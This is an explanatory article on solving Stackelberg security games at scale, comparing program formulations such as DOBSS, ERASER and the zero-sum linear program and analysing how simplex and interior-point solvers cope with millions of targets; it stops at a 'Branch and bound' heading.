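# Why mathematical-programming solvers for security games fail at millions of targets, and what can replace them

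## What is a security game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect everything, and an attacker, who picks a place to strike. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Several security agencies use such models in their daily work. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems that place checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, assign US air marshals to flights, plan Coast Guard patrols, schedule fare inspections on public transport and direct wildlife rangers.

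In each case, somebody has to use the model to calculate how often a guard should stand in each place. The usual method is to write this as an optimisation problem and pass it to a solver, which is general-purpose software for such problems. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), a study of these games, tests how its method scales on games with 40 to 400 targets. It is much less clear that a solver can handle millions of targets, and some researchers have said flatly that it cannot.

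### Targets, resources and payoffs

The basic model here follows *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). There are n targets that the attacker can strike and the defender can protect. The defender has m resources, such as guards, dog teams or inspections, where m is smaller than n. In the simplest version, each resource covers one target, which can be any of the n.

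Each target has four payoffs. The defender and the attacker each get one payoff if the attacker hits the target while a resource covers it, and another if no resource does. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, an attack on a covered target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered target gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30.

In a security game, both sides' payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether that target is covered. If the attacker strikes terminal 3, a guard at terminal 5 makes no difference to either payoff. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) also includes in its definition the condition that covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The fastest algorithms depend on this condition.

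### Why the defender randomises

A pure strategy for the defender is a single assignment of resources to targets. Its weakness is that an attacker who watches for long enough learns it.

A small example game has three targets, worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker, and the defender has one guard. The attacker gains nothing from a guarded target, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always stands at the target worth 10, the attacker strikes the one worth 6. If the guard always stands anywhere else, the attacker strikes the one worth 10. So the defender loses 6 even with the best fixed post.

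The alternative is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over assignments. Each morning the defender draws the day's assignment at random, with odds chosen in advance. The attacker may know the odds but not the day's assignment, because, as Xu explains, the attacker has to plan the attack before the defender draws it.

The probability of guarding each target matters. If the guard spends one day in three at each target, the target worth 10 is unguarded two days in three. An attack on it then gains the attacker 6.67 on average, which is worse for the defender than the fixed guard. A third policy puts the guard at the target worth 10 five days in eight, at the target worth 6 three days in eight, and never at the remaining target. The table gives the attacker's average gain from each target under the three policies.

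| Target | Value to attacker | Guard always at target 1 | One day in three at each | Coverage (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| **Attacker's best choice** | | **6** | **6.67** | **3.75** |

The values in the last column are 10 × (1 − 0.625) = 3.75 for target 1 and 6 × (1 − 0.375) = 3.75 for target 2. Target 3 is unprotected, but the attacker still has no reason to go there. The defender cannot improve on 3.75, because pushing both larger targets below that level would take more than 0.625 of a guard at target 1 and more than 0.375 at target 2, and there is only one guard.

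The list (0.625, 0.375, 0) is a coverage vector: for each target, the probability that a resource protects it. Once the defender has fixed it, either side's expected payoff from an attack on a given target is a weighted average:

expected payoff = coverage × (payoff if covered) + (1 − coverage) × (payoff if uncovered)

With the four payoffs from Kiekintveld and colleagues' example, coverage of 0.5 gives the attacker an expected payoff of 10 and the defender −7.5. At coverage of 0.75, the attacker's expected payoff is 0 and the defender's is −1.25. The attack set is the set of targets with the highest expected payoff for the attacker under a given coverage vector. In the three-target game, it contains targets 1 and 2, which tie at 3.75.

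With several resources, a coverage vector holds less information than the mixed strategy behind it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a defender who covers targets 1 and 2 on half the days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half. The coverage vector is (0.5, 1, 0.5), which does not record which targets had guards on the same day. That information isn't needed, because payoffs depend only on the attacked target. Kiekintveld and colleagues also proved that if any resource can go to any target, every list of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than m corresponds to some mixed strategy. The defender can therefore choose the n probabilities first and work out the assignments afterwards.

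### What counts as a solution

A security game is a type of Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other observes it and responds. The idea comes from the economics of two competing firms. In a security game, the defender leads and the attacker follows. Solving the game means finding the mixed strategy that gives the defender the best outcome, given that the attacker will choose the response that is best for the attacker.

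The description so far doesn't specify which target the attacker chooses when indifferent, as between targets 1 and 2 in the three-target game. The standard convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks every tie in the defender's favour. In this game the defender loses 3.75 either way, but in other games the choice can matter a great deal, as a small example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

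| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays a, which gives a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to playing a or b with equal probability, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. The leader then expects 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie by choosing d, but only 0.5 if the follower chooses c.

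The usual defence of the convention is that the leader can remove the tie and lose almost nothing. Playing b with probability 0.51 makes d strictly better for the follower, and the leader still collects 2.49. Bulinski and colleagues object that the follower then loses only 0.02 by picking c, and a slightly careless follower who does so reduces the leader's payoff to 0.49. They proved that when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability one, either a pure strategy or a mixed strategy with this fragility. A security game repeats the same few payoffs across many assignments, so its payoffs are far from a random draw and the theorem does not strictly apply. Bulinski and colleagues still extend the warning to security games, which seems fair.

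The difficulty disappears in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, because if the attacker is indifferent between two targets, so is the defender. The three-target game is zero-sum, and so is the fare-inspection game that Xu describes, in which a caught passenger's fine goes to the transit authority and an uncaught passenger's saving comes out of its revenue. Counter-terrorism games may not be zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker may care about propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, without the defender gaining or losing a matching amount. Solution methods for security games therefore have to handle both kinds, though zero-sum games are usually much easier to solve.

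The attacker may not watch the defender before striking, since plainclothes officers are hard to observe and some attackers do not bother to look. The natural solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. For the basic game, with one target per resource, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. This result does not always hold when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

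### Linear, mixed-integer and polynomial programs

In this field a "program" is an optimisation problem written in a standard form: a list of unknowns, a set of constraints on them, and a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. For the three-target game the unknowns are the coverages c₁, c₂ and c₃ and the attacker's best payoff v. The program reads:

- minimise v
- subject to 10(1 − c₁) ≤ v, 6(1 − c₂) ≤ v and 2(1 − c₃) ≤ v
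- and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 1, with each coverage between 0 and 1

This is a linear program because every term is either a constant or a constant times an unknown. The three inequalities in the second line force v to be at least the attacker's gain from any target, and the third line allows for one guard. A solver returns v = 3.75 and the coverage vector from the table.

When the game is not zero-sum, the defender's payoff depends on which target in the attack set the attacker chooses, so the program has to identify that target. Kiekintveld and colleagues do this by giving each target an extra unknown that must be 1 if the target is attacked and 0 otherwise. A linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program. They solved theirs with CPLEX, a commercial solver.

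A polynomial program can contain products of unknowns. These products appear when a guard makes several random moves in a row. If a patrol goes from A to B with probability x, and from B to C with probability y, then the chance that a patrol at A makes both moves is x times y. If the defender chooses both x and y, the problem is no longer linear.

A solver takes a program in one of these forms and searches for the best values of the unknowns. It needs no information about guards or airports, so anyone who can write down the constraints can use software that others have spent decades developing. The solver's guarantees depend on the form of the program. For linear programs, some methods have running times that provably grow at a moderate rate with the size of the program. No such guarantee is known for mixed-integer programs in general, and the worst cases take exponentially long. On a polynomial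 program, a solver may stop at an answer that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

### Static allocation and patrolling

Everything so far concerns static allocation, in which the defender assigns resources once, the attacker strikes once, and the target is either covered at that moment or not.

In a patrolling game, the defender has k patrollers who move between targets, each visiting one target per time step. The attack length of a target is the number of time steps the attacker needs to complete an attack there. The defender stops an attack by visiting the target before that time runs out.

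The order of the patroller's visits now matters, as well as their frequency. Suppose one patroller guards two equally valuable targets, and an attack on either takes two steps. A patroller who alternates between the targets catches every attack, even though the attacker can predict every move. A patroller who tosses a fair coin at each step misses a given target twice in a row one time in four, and so catches only three attacks in four. Both patrollers spend half their time at each target, so their coverage probabilities are identical. If an attack takes only one step, the alternating patrol catches nothing, because the attacker can wait for the patroller to arrive at a target and then strike it as the patroller leaves.

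That last manoeuvre depends on a more dangerous attacker than the one in the static game. *Patrolling security games* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2012) gave this family of games its name and singles out the attacker's freedom to wait outside as long as necessary, follow the patroller's movements and choose when to strike. The attacker in the static game knows the odds but never sees the day's assignment, whereas the attacker in the patrolling game also sees where the patrollers are now and doesn't know only their future random choices. The defender's strategy therefore becomes a rule that turns the history of visits into probabilities for the next move, and there are vastly more such rules than coverage vectors.

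### Where millions of targets come from

Security games with millions of targets come from computer networks, where a patroller is a software process that can jump from any target to any other in one step. Physical settings such as airports have far fewer targets. Even the air marshals' problem, which Kiekintveld and colleagues described as daunting, involved about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day.

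*Synthesizing Efficient Solutions for Patrolling Problems in the Internet Environment* (Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák, 2018) describes two of them. One is a large surveillance system. A program that looks for intruders in camera images can handle perhaps hundreds of images a second, and fewer if it also searches for a face in a database of suspects. With enough cameras, the system cannot analyse every stream at once, so it has to switch among them. The cameras are the targets, the analysis processes are the patrollers, and the attack length is the time a burglar needs.

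To show the scale, Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák cite an estimate by the market-research firm IHS of 245 million professionally installed cameras worldwide in 2014. That figure overstates the size of any one game. According to IPVM's *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide*, only about 20 per cent of them, roughly 49 million, were network cameras, and those belonged to many separate owners. A game has one defender, so its size depends on how many cameras one operator can direct.

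Security Systems News' *Verkada launches four new U.S. offices, new international hub amid record sales* reports that the security firm Verkada has more than 2 million devices online in 171 countries, and that its cameras process over 400 million images an hour at peak times, or about one image per device every 18 seconds. The device count includes door controls and air-quality sensors, so the rate per camera must be somewhat higher, and Verkada's customers would not all want a common defence. Still, a single platform already has targets in the low millions. A single defender with a billion targets is much further off, since ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecast 1.2 billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2030.

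The other case is software that runs on machines its maker does not control. A user who wants to extract a secret from the code or tamper with it needs time to analyse it. *A security game model for remote software protection* (Basilico, Lanzi and Monga, 2016) studies a defence in which the maker keeps replacing components of the program over the network, so the attacker has to restart the analysis. Each component on each client machine is a target, and an update is a patroller's visit. The server can send only so many updates at a time. A popular application has a very large number of clients, and splitting each client into separately updated modules multiplies the number of targets. Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák think that hundreds of millions of modules are easily possible.

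Most algorithms for security games rest on mathematical programming, which includes linear, mixed-integer and polynomial programs. Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák called that approach infeasible in a setting where the number of targets "can easily reach a billion", and proposed splitting the game into small parts instead. They report run times only for their own method, not for a mathematical-programming solver on a game of that size.

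*Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, gives as the reason that the size of the program is usually proportional to the number of targets. Taken alone, that is a weak reason, because linear growth is modest and a linear program with a million unknowns is much easier to solve than a polynomial program with a million unknowns. The claim may therefore hold for patrolling, which both papers study, but not for static allocation.

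## How large does the program become as targets are added?

The size of the program for a given security game depends heavily on how the game is formulated. With a million targets and 10,000 guards, one formulation has about a million unknowns, while in another the number of unknowns has more than 24,000 digits.

A solver stores a program as a table with one column for each unknown and one row for each constraint. Most entries are usually zero, and solvers store only the nonzero ones, so their number is a good guide to the memory a program needs. In the three-target program from the previous section, the row 10(1 − c₁) ≤ v has two nonzero entries, one for c₁ and one for v. It would still have two if the game had a million targets. The counts below leave out limits on a single unknown, such as c₁ ≤ 1, because solvers store those separately.

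### Normal form and compact form

The standard way to write down a game is the normal form, a table with a row for each of the defender's pure strategies, a column for each of the attacker's, and both players' payoffs in every cell. In the basic security game, the attacker has n pure strategies, one per target. The defender has "n choose m" pure strategies, one for each way of choosing m of the n targets.

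This list is manageable for a small game. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that the system at Los Angeles International Airport worked with roughly 800 assignments of dog teams to terminals. With 100 targets and 10 resources, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments. Each player's payoff table has 100 times as many entries, which would fill about 14 petabytes at eight bytes each. One more target would add 1.9 × 10¹² assignments. With a million targets and the same 10 resources, there are 2.8 × 10⁵³ assignments.

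The compact form replaces the list of assignments with the coverage vector. For n targets, Kiekintveld and colleagues count n numbers for the defender's strategy and 4n for the payoffs, so a game with a million targets fits in about 40 megabytes. The number of resources, m, no longer affects the size because it appears only once, as the limit on total coverage.

The defender still has to turn the coverage vector into actual assignments, but needs only a tiny part of the full list to do so. Some mixture of at most n + 1 assignments always produces the required coverage (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2016, *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games*). *Playing Stackelberg Security Games in Perfect Formulations* (Bustamante, Bucarey and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to find such a mixture in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the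 problem's size.

### One linear program per target

If the defender knew which target the attacker would choose, finding the best coverage would be a linear program. The multiple-LP method, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, tries every possible choice in turn. For a candidate target s, the program in compact form reads:

- maximise the defender's expected payoff from an attack on s
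- subject to: attacker's expected payoff at t ≤ attacker's expected payoff at s, for every other target t
- and c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ m, with each coverage between 0 and 1

The second line ensures that s is a best choice for the attacker. The defender solves all n programs and keeps the solution with the highest payoff. Ties need no special treatment because each tied target has its own program.

In the three-target game, with values 10, 6 and 2 and one guard, the programs for targets 1 and 2 both give the defender −3.75. The program for target 3 has no solution. To make target 3 the attacker's best choice, the defender would have to reduce the attacker's payoff at the other two targets to 2 or less. That takes coverage of at least 0.8 at target 1 and 0.67 at target 2, which adds up to more than one guard.

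Each program has n unknowns, n rows and about 3n nonzero entries. That is small for a single program, but a million targets require a million programs with a million rows each. If a solver took one second per program, all of them would take 11.6 days. The programs do not depend on one another, so 1,000 processors at that speed would need about 17 minutes.

The method also works on a game in normal form, with one unknown per assignment instead of one per target. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) uses this version and notes that the method's running time is polynomial only in the size of the game written out in full. A network with a short description can have exponentially many defender strategies.

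*GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test games built from public data, reports solving times for both versions. The compact version took 0.015 seconds on a game with 10 targets in a national park in Cameroon and 0.030 seconds on one with 23 targets in Manhattan's Chinatown. The normal-form version took 0.46 seconds and 838 seconds on games in the same two places. The comparison is loose because the normal-form games also allowed one resource to cover several targets, but the increase from 0.46 to 838 seconds fits the growth of the list.

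Combining the programs would avoid having to solve a million of them separately. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) did this for normal-form games, using a single linear program with a block of unknowns for each attacker choice. They proved that some optimal solution uses only one block. On games with 50 strategies per player, the combined program was usually much faster to solve than the separate ones. In preliminary tests on larger games it scaled badly, and they suspected that memory was the reason.

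Casorrán and colleagues derived a corresponding program for security games with one attacker. It has a separate coverage vector for each possible attack, so n targets produce n² unknowns and about 2n² rows. The program is linear and has no whole-number unknowns, so in theory it is easy to solve. But at a million targets it has 10¹² unknowns, whose values would take eight terabytes to store, so it is far too big to load.

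### DOBSS

The multiple-LP method scales even worse when the defender does not know which type of attacker to expect. Suppose there are two types, such as a thief and a saboteur, who value the targets differently. The defender must choose one coverage vector for both, so the method requires solving one linear program for every pair of targets the two might choose. With a million targets, that is 10¹² linear programs.

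*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced a mixed-integer program for such games called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which became the core of the Los Angeles airport system. The program has a 0-or-1 unknown for each pair of attacker type and target, and the solver searches for the right combination of values. In a small test with two houses to protect and 14 types of robber, the multiple-LP method had 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations to go through and took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds.

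DOBSS, however, works on the normal form and makes it bigger. The defender's payoff contains products of two unknowns, the probability of an assignment and a 0-or-1 unknown for whether a target is attacked. To keep the program linear, DOBSS replaces each product with a new unknown. A game with one attacker type therefore needs an unknown for every pair of an assignment and a target.

With 20 targets and 5 resources, there are 15,504 assignments, and DOBSS has 310,080 continuous unknowns, 20 binary unknowns (restricted to 0 or 1) and 31,090 constraints. The largest constraints are the two per target that make the attacker choose a best target. Each can involve all 310,080 continuous unknowns, so together they can add up to about 12 million nonzero entries to the constraint matrix. With 25 targets, this maximum rises to about 66 million.

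### ERASER

ERASER, short for Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources, is the mixed-integer program that Kiekintveld and colleagues built on the compact form. It has four kinds of unknown. The coverage of target t is cₜ, and aₜ is 1 if the attacker chooses target t and 0 otherwise. The defender's expected payoff is d, and the attacker's is v. Z is a fixed number, chosen to be much larger than any payoff in the game. The program reads:

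- maximise d
- subject to: a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1, with each aₜ equal to 0 or 1
- c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ m, with each cₜ between 0 and 1
- d − (defender's expected payoff at t) ≤ (1 − aₜ) × Z, for every target t
- 0 ≤ v − (attacker's expected payoff at t) ≤ (1 − aₜ) × Z, for every target t

Each expected payoff is the weighted average from the previous section, so its only unknown is cₜ. The second line makes the attacker choose exactly one target, and the third limits the resources.

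The large constant Z switches constraints on and off. At a target the attacker does not choose, aₜ is 0 and the right-hand side is Z, which is too large for the constraint to have any effect. At the chosen target the right-hand side is 0, so the fourth line prevents d from exceeding the defender's actual payoff there. In the last line, the left-hand inequality makes v at least as large as the attacker's payoff at every target, and the right-hand inequality makes v no larger than the attacker's payoff at the chosen target. The chosen target must therefore be one of the attacker's best.

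Setting a₁ to 1 and the other a's to 0 gives exactly the multiple-LP program for target 1. ERASER therefore contains all n of those linear programs, but they share one set of coverages, so its size is proportional to n instead of n². However, the solver must also determine which of the n binary unknowns should be 1.

At a million targets, ERASER has 2,000,002 unknowns, half of them binary. Counting the last line as two rows per target, it has 3,000,002 rows and about 10 million nonzero entries. Each entry takes roughly 12 bytes, eight for its value and four for its position, so the whole table needs about 120 megabytes, which any current laptop can hold. If ERASER fails at this size, the cause must be how solvers handle the binary unknowns and the large constants, which the next section covers. Casorrán and colleagues worked out the smallest safe constant for each target. For the attacker's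 rows, it is the attacker's highest payoff anywhere in the game minus the lowest payoff at that target.

### The zero-sum linear program

In a zero-sum game, lowering the attacker's best payoff is the same as raising the defender's, so one linear program is enough. It extends the three-target program from the previous section to n targets and m resources.

This program has n + 1 unknowns and n + 1 rows. Each target has a row that keeps the attacker's payoff there at or below v, and one more row limits the resources. Each target's row has two nonzero entries and the resource row has n, for a total of 3n. A million targets give 3 million nonzero entries, or about 36 megabytes. Only the resource row and the shared unknown v connect one target with another.

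The table gives the size of each formulation for a million targets and one attacker type. The first two rows assume 10 resources; the sizes in the other rows don't depend on the number of resources.

| Formulation | Programs | Unknowns in each | Rows in each | Nonzero entries in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-LP method, normal form | 1,000,000 | 2.8 × 10⁵³ | 1 million | 2.8 × 10⁵⁹ |
| DOBSS | 1 | 2.8 × 10⁵⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁵³ | 5.5 × 10⁶⁵ |
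| Multiple-LP method, compact form | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Combined linear program of Casorrán and colleagues | 1 | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² |
| ERASER | 1 | 2 million (half binary) | 3 million | 10 million |
| Zero-sum linear program | 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |

For the same number of targets, the programs differ in size because each new target adds more to some than to others. In the zero-sum program, a new target adds one unknown, one constraint row and three nonzero entries, however many targets there already are. In ERASER, it adds two unknowns, one of them binary. In the combined linear program, the millionth target adds about two million unknowns, because it needs a coverage unknown in every existing block and a new block of its own. In the normal form with 10 resources, the millionth target adds about 2.8 × 10⁴⁸ assignments, each covering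 it and nine other targets.

In static allocation, the formulations that fit in memory are the ones whose size is proportional to n, so Brázdil and colleagues' objection to proportional growth does not apply.

### The experiments of 2009

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared ERASER with DOBSS, then the fastest known method for general Stackelberg games with several attacker types. They used a machine with two 3.2 GHz Xeon processors and 2 GB of memory, and the CPLEX 9.0 solver with default settings. The payoffs were random whole numbers, between 0 and 100 for the defender on a covered target and the attacker on an uncovered one, and between −100 and 0 for the defender on an uncovered target and the attacker on a covered one. Each data point was an average over 20 games unless they said otherwise.

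The first test had 5 resources and up to 20 targets. At 20 targets, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger problems before its running time became extreme.

Part of that early failure was due to DOBSS. On the same 20-target games, the multiple-LP method would have needed 20 linear programs, each with 15,504 unknowns and about 300,000 nonzero entries, compared with 12 million nonzero entries in DOBSS. DOBSS has an advantage in games with several attacker types, but these games had only one. The normal form would still soon have become unusable as targets were added. In the second test, which had 25 resources and up to 3,000 targets, the largest games had more than 10⁶⁰ possible assignments.

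ERASER solved those largest games in 13.30 minutes. Kiekintveld and colleagues reported no ERASER times for larger games, so this result doesn't show where ERASER fails. ORIGAMI, a solver-free algorithm from the same paper, took only seconds. A later section explains how it works.

The third test used one game from the Los Angeles airport and two air-marshal games. Each air-marshal game covered a week of real, publicly listed flights, but with hypothetical payoffs and marshal capabilities. Because one marshal's trip covers two flights, Kiekintveld and colleagues solved these games with ERASER-C, an extension that allows such schedules. Each time is an average over 20 runs of the same game.

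| Game | Defender actions in DOBSS | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport, dog teams | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 435.6 s | 1.57 s |

These results are dated, because computers now have far more than 2 gigabytes of memory and CPLEX 9.0 is an old version. The comparison between the formulations is much less dated than the running times, since the gap between a list of 10⁶⁰ assignments and a vector of 3,000 coverages does not depend on the hardware.

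The random payoffs are another reason for caution. Krever and colleagues proved that in a similar kind of random game, a defender with very few resources does almost as well as possible. With many targets and unrelated payoffs, there is nearly always one target that attracts the attacker but where an attack would do the defender almost no harm, and a little coverage elsewhere is enough to steer the attacker towards it. Real games seldom have such a target. In the Chinatown game that took 838 seconds in normal form, replacing the real target values with random ones cut the time to 116 seconds. In the compact version, random values made almost no difference, so it is unclear whether they made ERASER look faster in 2009 than it would have with real ones.

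### What recent papers start from

Many recent papers still begin with a mixed-integer program. *VCAO* (2026), which models the search for security flaws in operating systems as a game, adapts DOBSS for several attacker types. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses binary variables and large constants to compute the defender's best allocation, as ERASER does. Unlike ERASER, it handles several types of attacker who may strike more than one target.

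Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, go further and say that even a one-shot game quickly becomes harder to solve as targets are added, because of the integer constraints. This is a fair description of ERASER, but it overstates the difficulty of the game, since against a single attacker type n linear programs of moderate size give the same answer without integer constraints. The paper itself studies a repeated game, in which the attacker's choice can depend on what both sides did in the previous round. That requires a binary unknown for every combination of two previous choices and one new one, or n³ in total, which is 10¹⁸ at a million targets.

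In other recent work, Krever and colleagues use the multiple-LP method for games in which each resource covers one target. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) presents software that accepts the defender's problem with the attacker's problem nested inside it, and uses a security game with n targets as an example.

Integer programs are easier to justify when there are several attacker types, because the problem is then NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2024) studies a game with several attacker types in which each target has its own protection cost and the defender has a fixed budget.

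The budget rules out the ordinary compact form. Suppose two targets cost 2 each to protect and the daily budget is 3. Coverage of 0.75 at both targets costs 3 on average, but the defender can never afford to protect both on the same day, so the two coverages cannot total more than 1. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues therefore return to a program with one unknown per assignment, and add assignments only when they would improve the solution.

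The tests used games with 20, 30 and 40 targets and two, four or six attacker types, run on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i9 processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. The existing formulation solved about 90 per cent of the games within an hour. The tighter formulation solved 98 per cent, and it took less than a fifth as long on the games that finished in time.

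## What goes wrong inside the solver?

At a million targets, the zero-sum linear program and ERASER both fit in a laptop's memory. Whether a solver can finish them depends on its method. The two classical methods for linear programs are the simplex method and interior-point methods. For mixed-integer programs, solvers use branch and bound, which solves a long series of linear programs. (The next section covers newer first-order methods.)

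Simplex takes too many steps, and a carelessly implemented interior-point method builds a matrix too large for an ordinary computer to store. Branch and bound relies on estimates that ERASER's large constants make useless.

### The simplex method

The simplex method starts by turning each constraint into an equation by adding a slack, an extra unknown equal to the amount of room left in the constraint. The three-target program has four constraints, one for each target and one for the guard, so it becomes four equations. At any moment, four of the unknowns form the basis. Every other unknown is set to one of its limits, such as a coverage of 0, and the equations then determine the values of the four in the basis. A pivot swaps one unknown into the basis and another out to improve the objective, and the method stops when no swap would improve it.

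Starting from no coverage at all, the three-target game takes two pivots.

| | Coverage | Attacker's best payoff v |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| After pivot 1 | (0.4, 0, 0) | 6 |
| After pivot 2 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 3.75 |

In the first pivot, c₁ enters the basis and rises until target 2 is as attractive as target 1. In the second, c₂ enters, and both coverages rise together until they use up the guard.

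If a target's coverage is strictly between 0 and 1, its coverage variable must be in the basis, and each pivot adds only one variable. Starting from no coverage, simplex therefore needs at least one pivot for every partly covered target. Suppose a zero-sum game has a million targets, 10,000 guards and target values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The best policy limits the attacker's expected payoff to about 8.62 and partly covers about 138,000 targets, so simplex needs at least 138,000 pivots. It usually needs more. A common rule of thumb is two or three pivots per row, or two to three million here, and on specially constructed programs the number grows exponentially.

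The work per pivot also grows with the number of targets, because every pivot that lowers v changes the slack in all million target rows. Two million such pivots make 2 × 10¹² changes, which would take over half an hour at a billion changes a second. The solver must also solve a system of equations at each pivot. Doubling both the targets and the guards roughly doubles the number of pivots and the work per pivot, so the total time roughly quadruples.

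Extra processors don't speed up simplex much. A typical solve takes thousands or millions of pivots, and each one depends on the result of the one before, as *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (Rothberg, 2026) explains. But simplex is useful for branch and bound because, after a small change to the program, it can restart from the old basis and often finishes quickly.

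### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method moves through the middle of the set of allowed solutions instead of from corner to corner. It usually needs only dozens of steps, but each step is slow because the solver must solve a large system of equations to find a direction. The matrix of that system is A × D × Aᵀ, where A is the table of constraints, Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and D holds one weight for each unknown.

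This matrix has one row and one column for each constraint. The entry for two different constraints is normally nonzero if they share an unknown. In the zero-sum program, v appears in every target's constraint, so every pair of targets has a nonzero entry. The table below gives the matrix for the three-target game with all weights set to 1. Where v contributes to an entry, the number after the arrow is the entry without that contribution.

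| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 102 → 101 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 10 |
| **Target 2** | 1 → 0 | 38 → 37 | 1 → 0 | 6 |
| **Target 3** | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 2 |
| **Guard** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

With a million targets, the full matrix has 10¹² entries, or about 8 terabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so a solver can store half of it, but that is still 4 terabytes. The solver then has to factorise the matrix, or write it as a product of triangular matrices that are easy to solve with. This takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a machine that performs a trillion operations a second would need almost four days for each step.

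Without v, only the diagonal and the guard's row and column are nonzero, about 3 million entries in total. The factorisation creates no new nonzero entries if the solver processes the targets first and the guard's row last, but the whole matrix fills up again if it starts with the guard's row. Solvers routinely look for a good order, and Gurobi's *Barrier Logging* describes this reordering as the first step of its interior-point algorithm.

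The column for v is a dense column, meaning that it has entries in a large share of the rows. A solver can set it aside, factorise the sparse matrix that remains, and correct for the missing column afterwards. With a single dense column, the correction takes one extra solve using the existing factors. *SDSL-Solver* (2026), a paper on a distributed solver for these systems, describes moving dense columns into a separate border as normal practice.

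Another remedy is the augmented system, a larger matrix that contains A itself instead of the product A × D × Aᵀ, so v's column still has only a million entries. In *A factorisation-based regularised interior point method using the augmented system*, Zanetti and Gondzio (2025) describe a new interior-point solver for HiGHS, an open-source optimisation library. They note that dense columns can make it impossible even to form the smaller matrix, so their solver chooses between the two systems. Developers of commercial solvers told them privately that their solvers use similar techniques.

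Judging by solver logs, this appears to work on programs with millions of rows. Gurobi's *Barrier Method and Crossover in Large-Scale LP Solving*, a page on its support site, includes a log for a program with 1.19 million rows after simplification. The program has 53 dense columns, and its factor has 1.3 billion entries and takes about 12 gigabytes. A full triangular factor would have had 700 billion entries. Another log on the site is for a program with 12.8 million rows and 1,238 dense columns, whose factor takes about 17 gigabytes. Xpress, FICO's commercial solver, also counts dense columns, according to FICO's *The Barrier Log*.

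The logs don't give a running time for the zero-sum program, because they come from programs that are not security games, and a column can count as dense without reaching every row. Judging by them, though, the zero-sum program should be manageable, since its factor has only about 2 million entries once v is handled separately. Each program in the compact multiple-LP method also has a dense column, which can be handled the same way. In the program for target s, it is the column for cₛ, because every other target's row compares its payoff with the payoff at s. The method still has to solve a million such programs.

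An interior-point solution is generally not a corner, so solvers often follow it with crossover, a procedure that moves the solution to a corner and can be slow. Rothberg describes crossover as very similar to simplex and almost as hard to run in parallel, though generally quick in practice. A defender who only needs a coverage vector can skip crossover, and HiGHS's *List of options* includes a setting that turns it off.

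### Branch and bound

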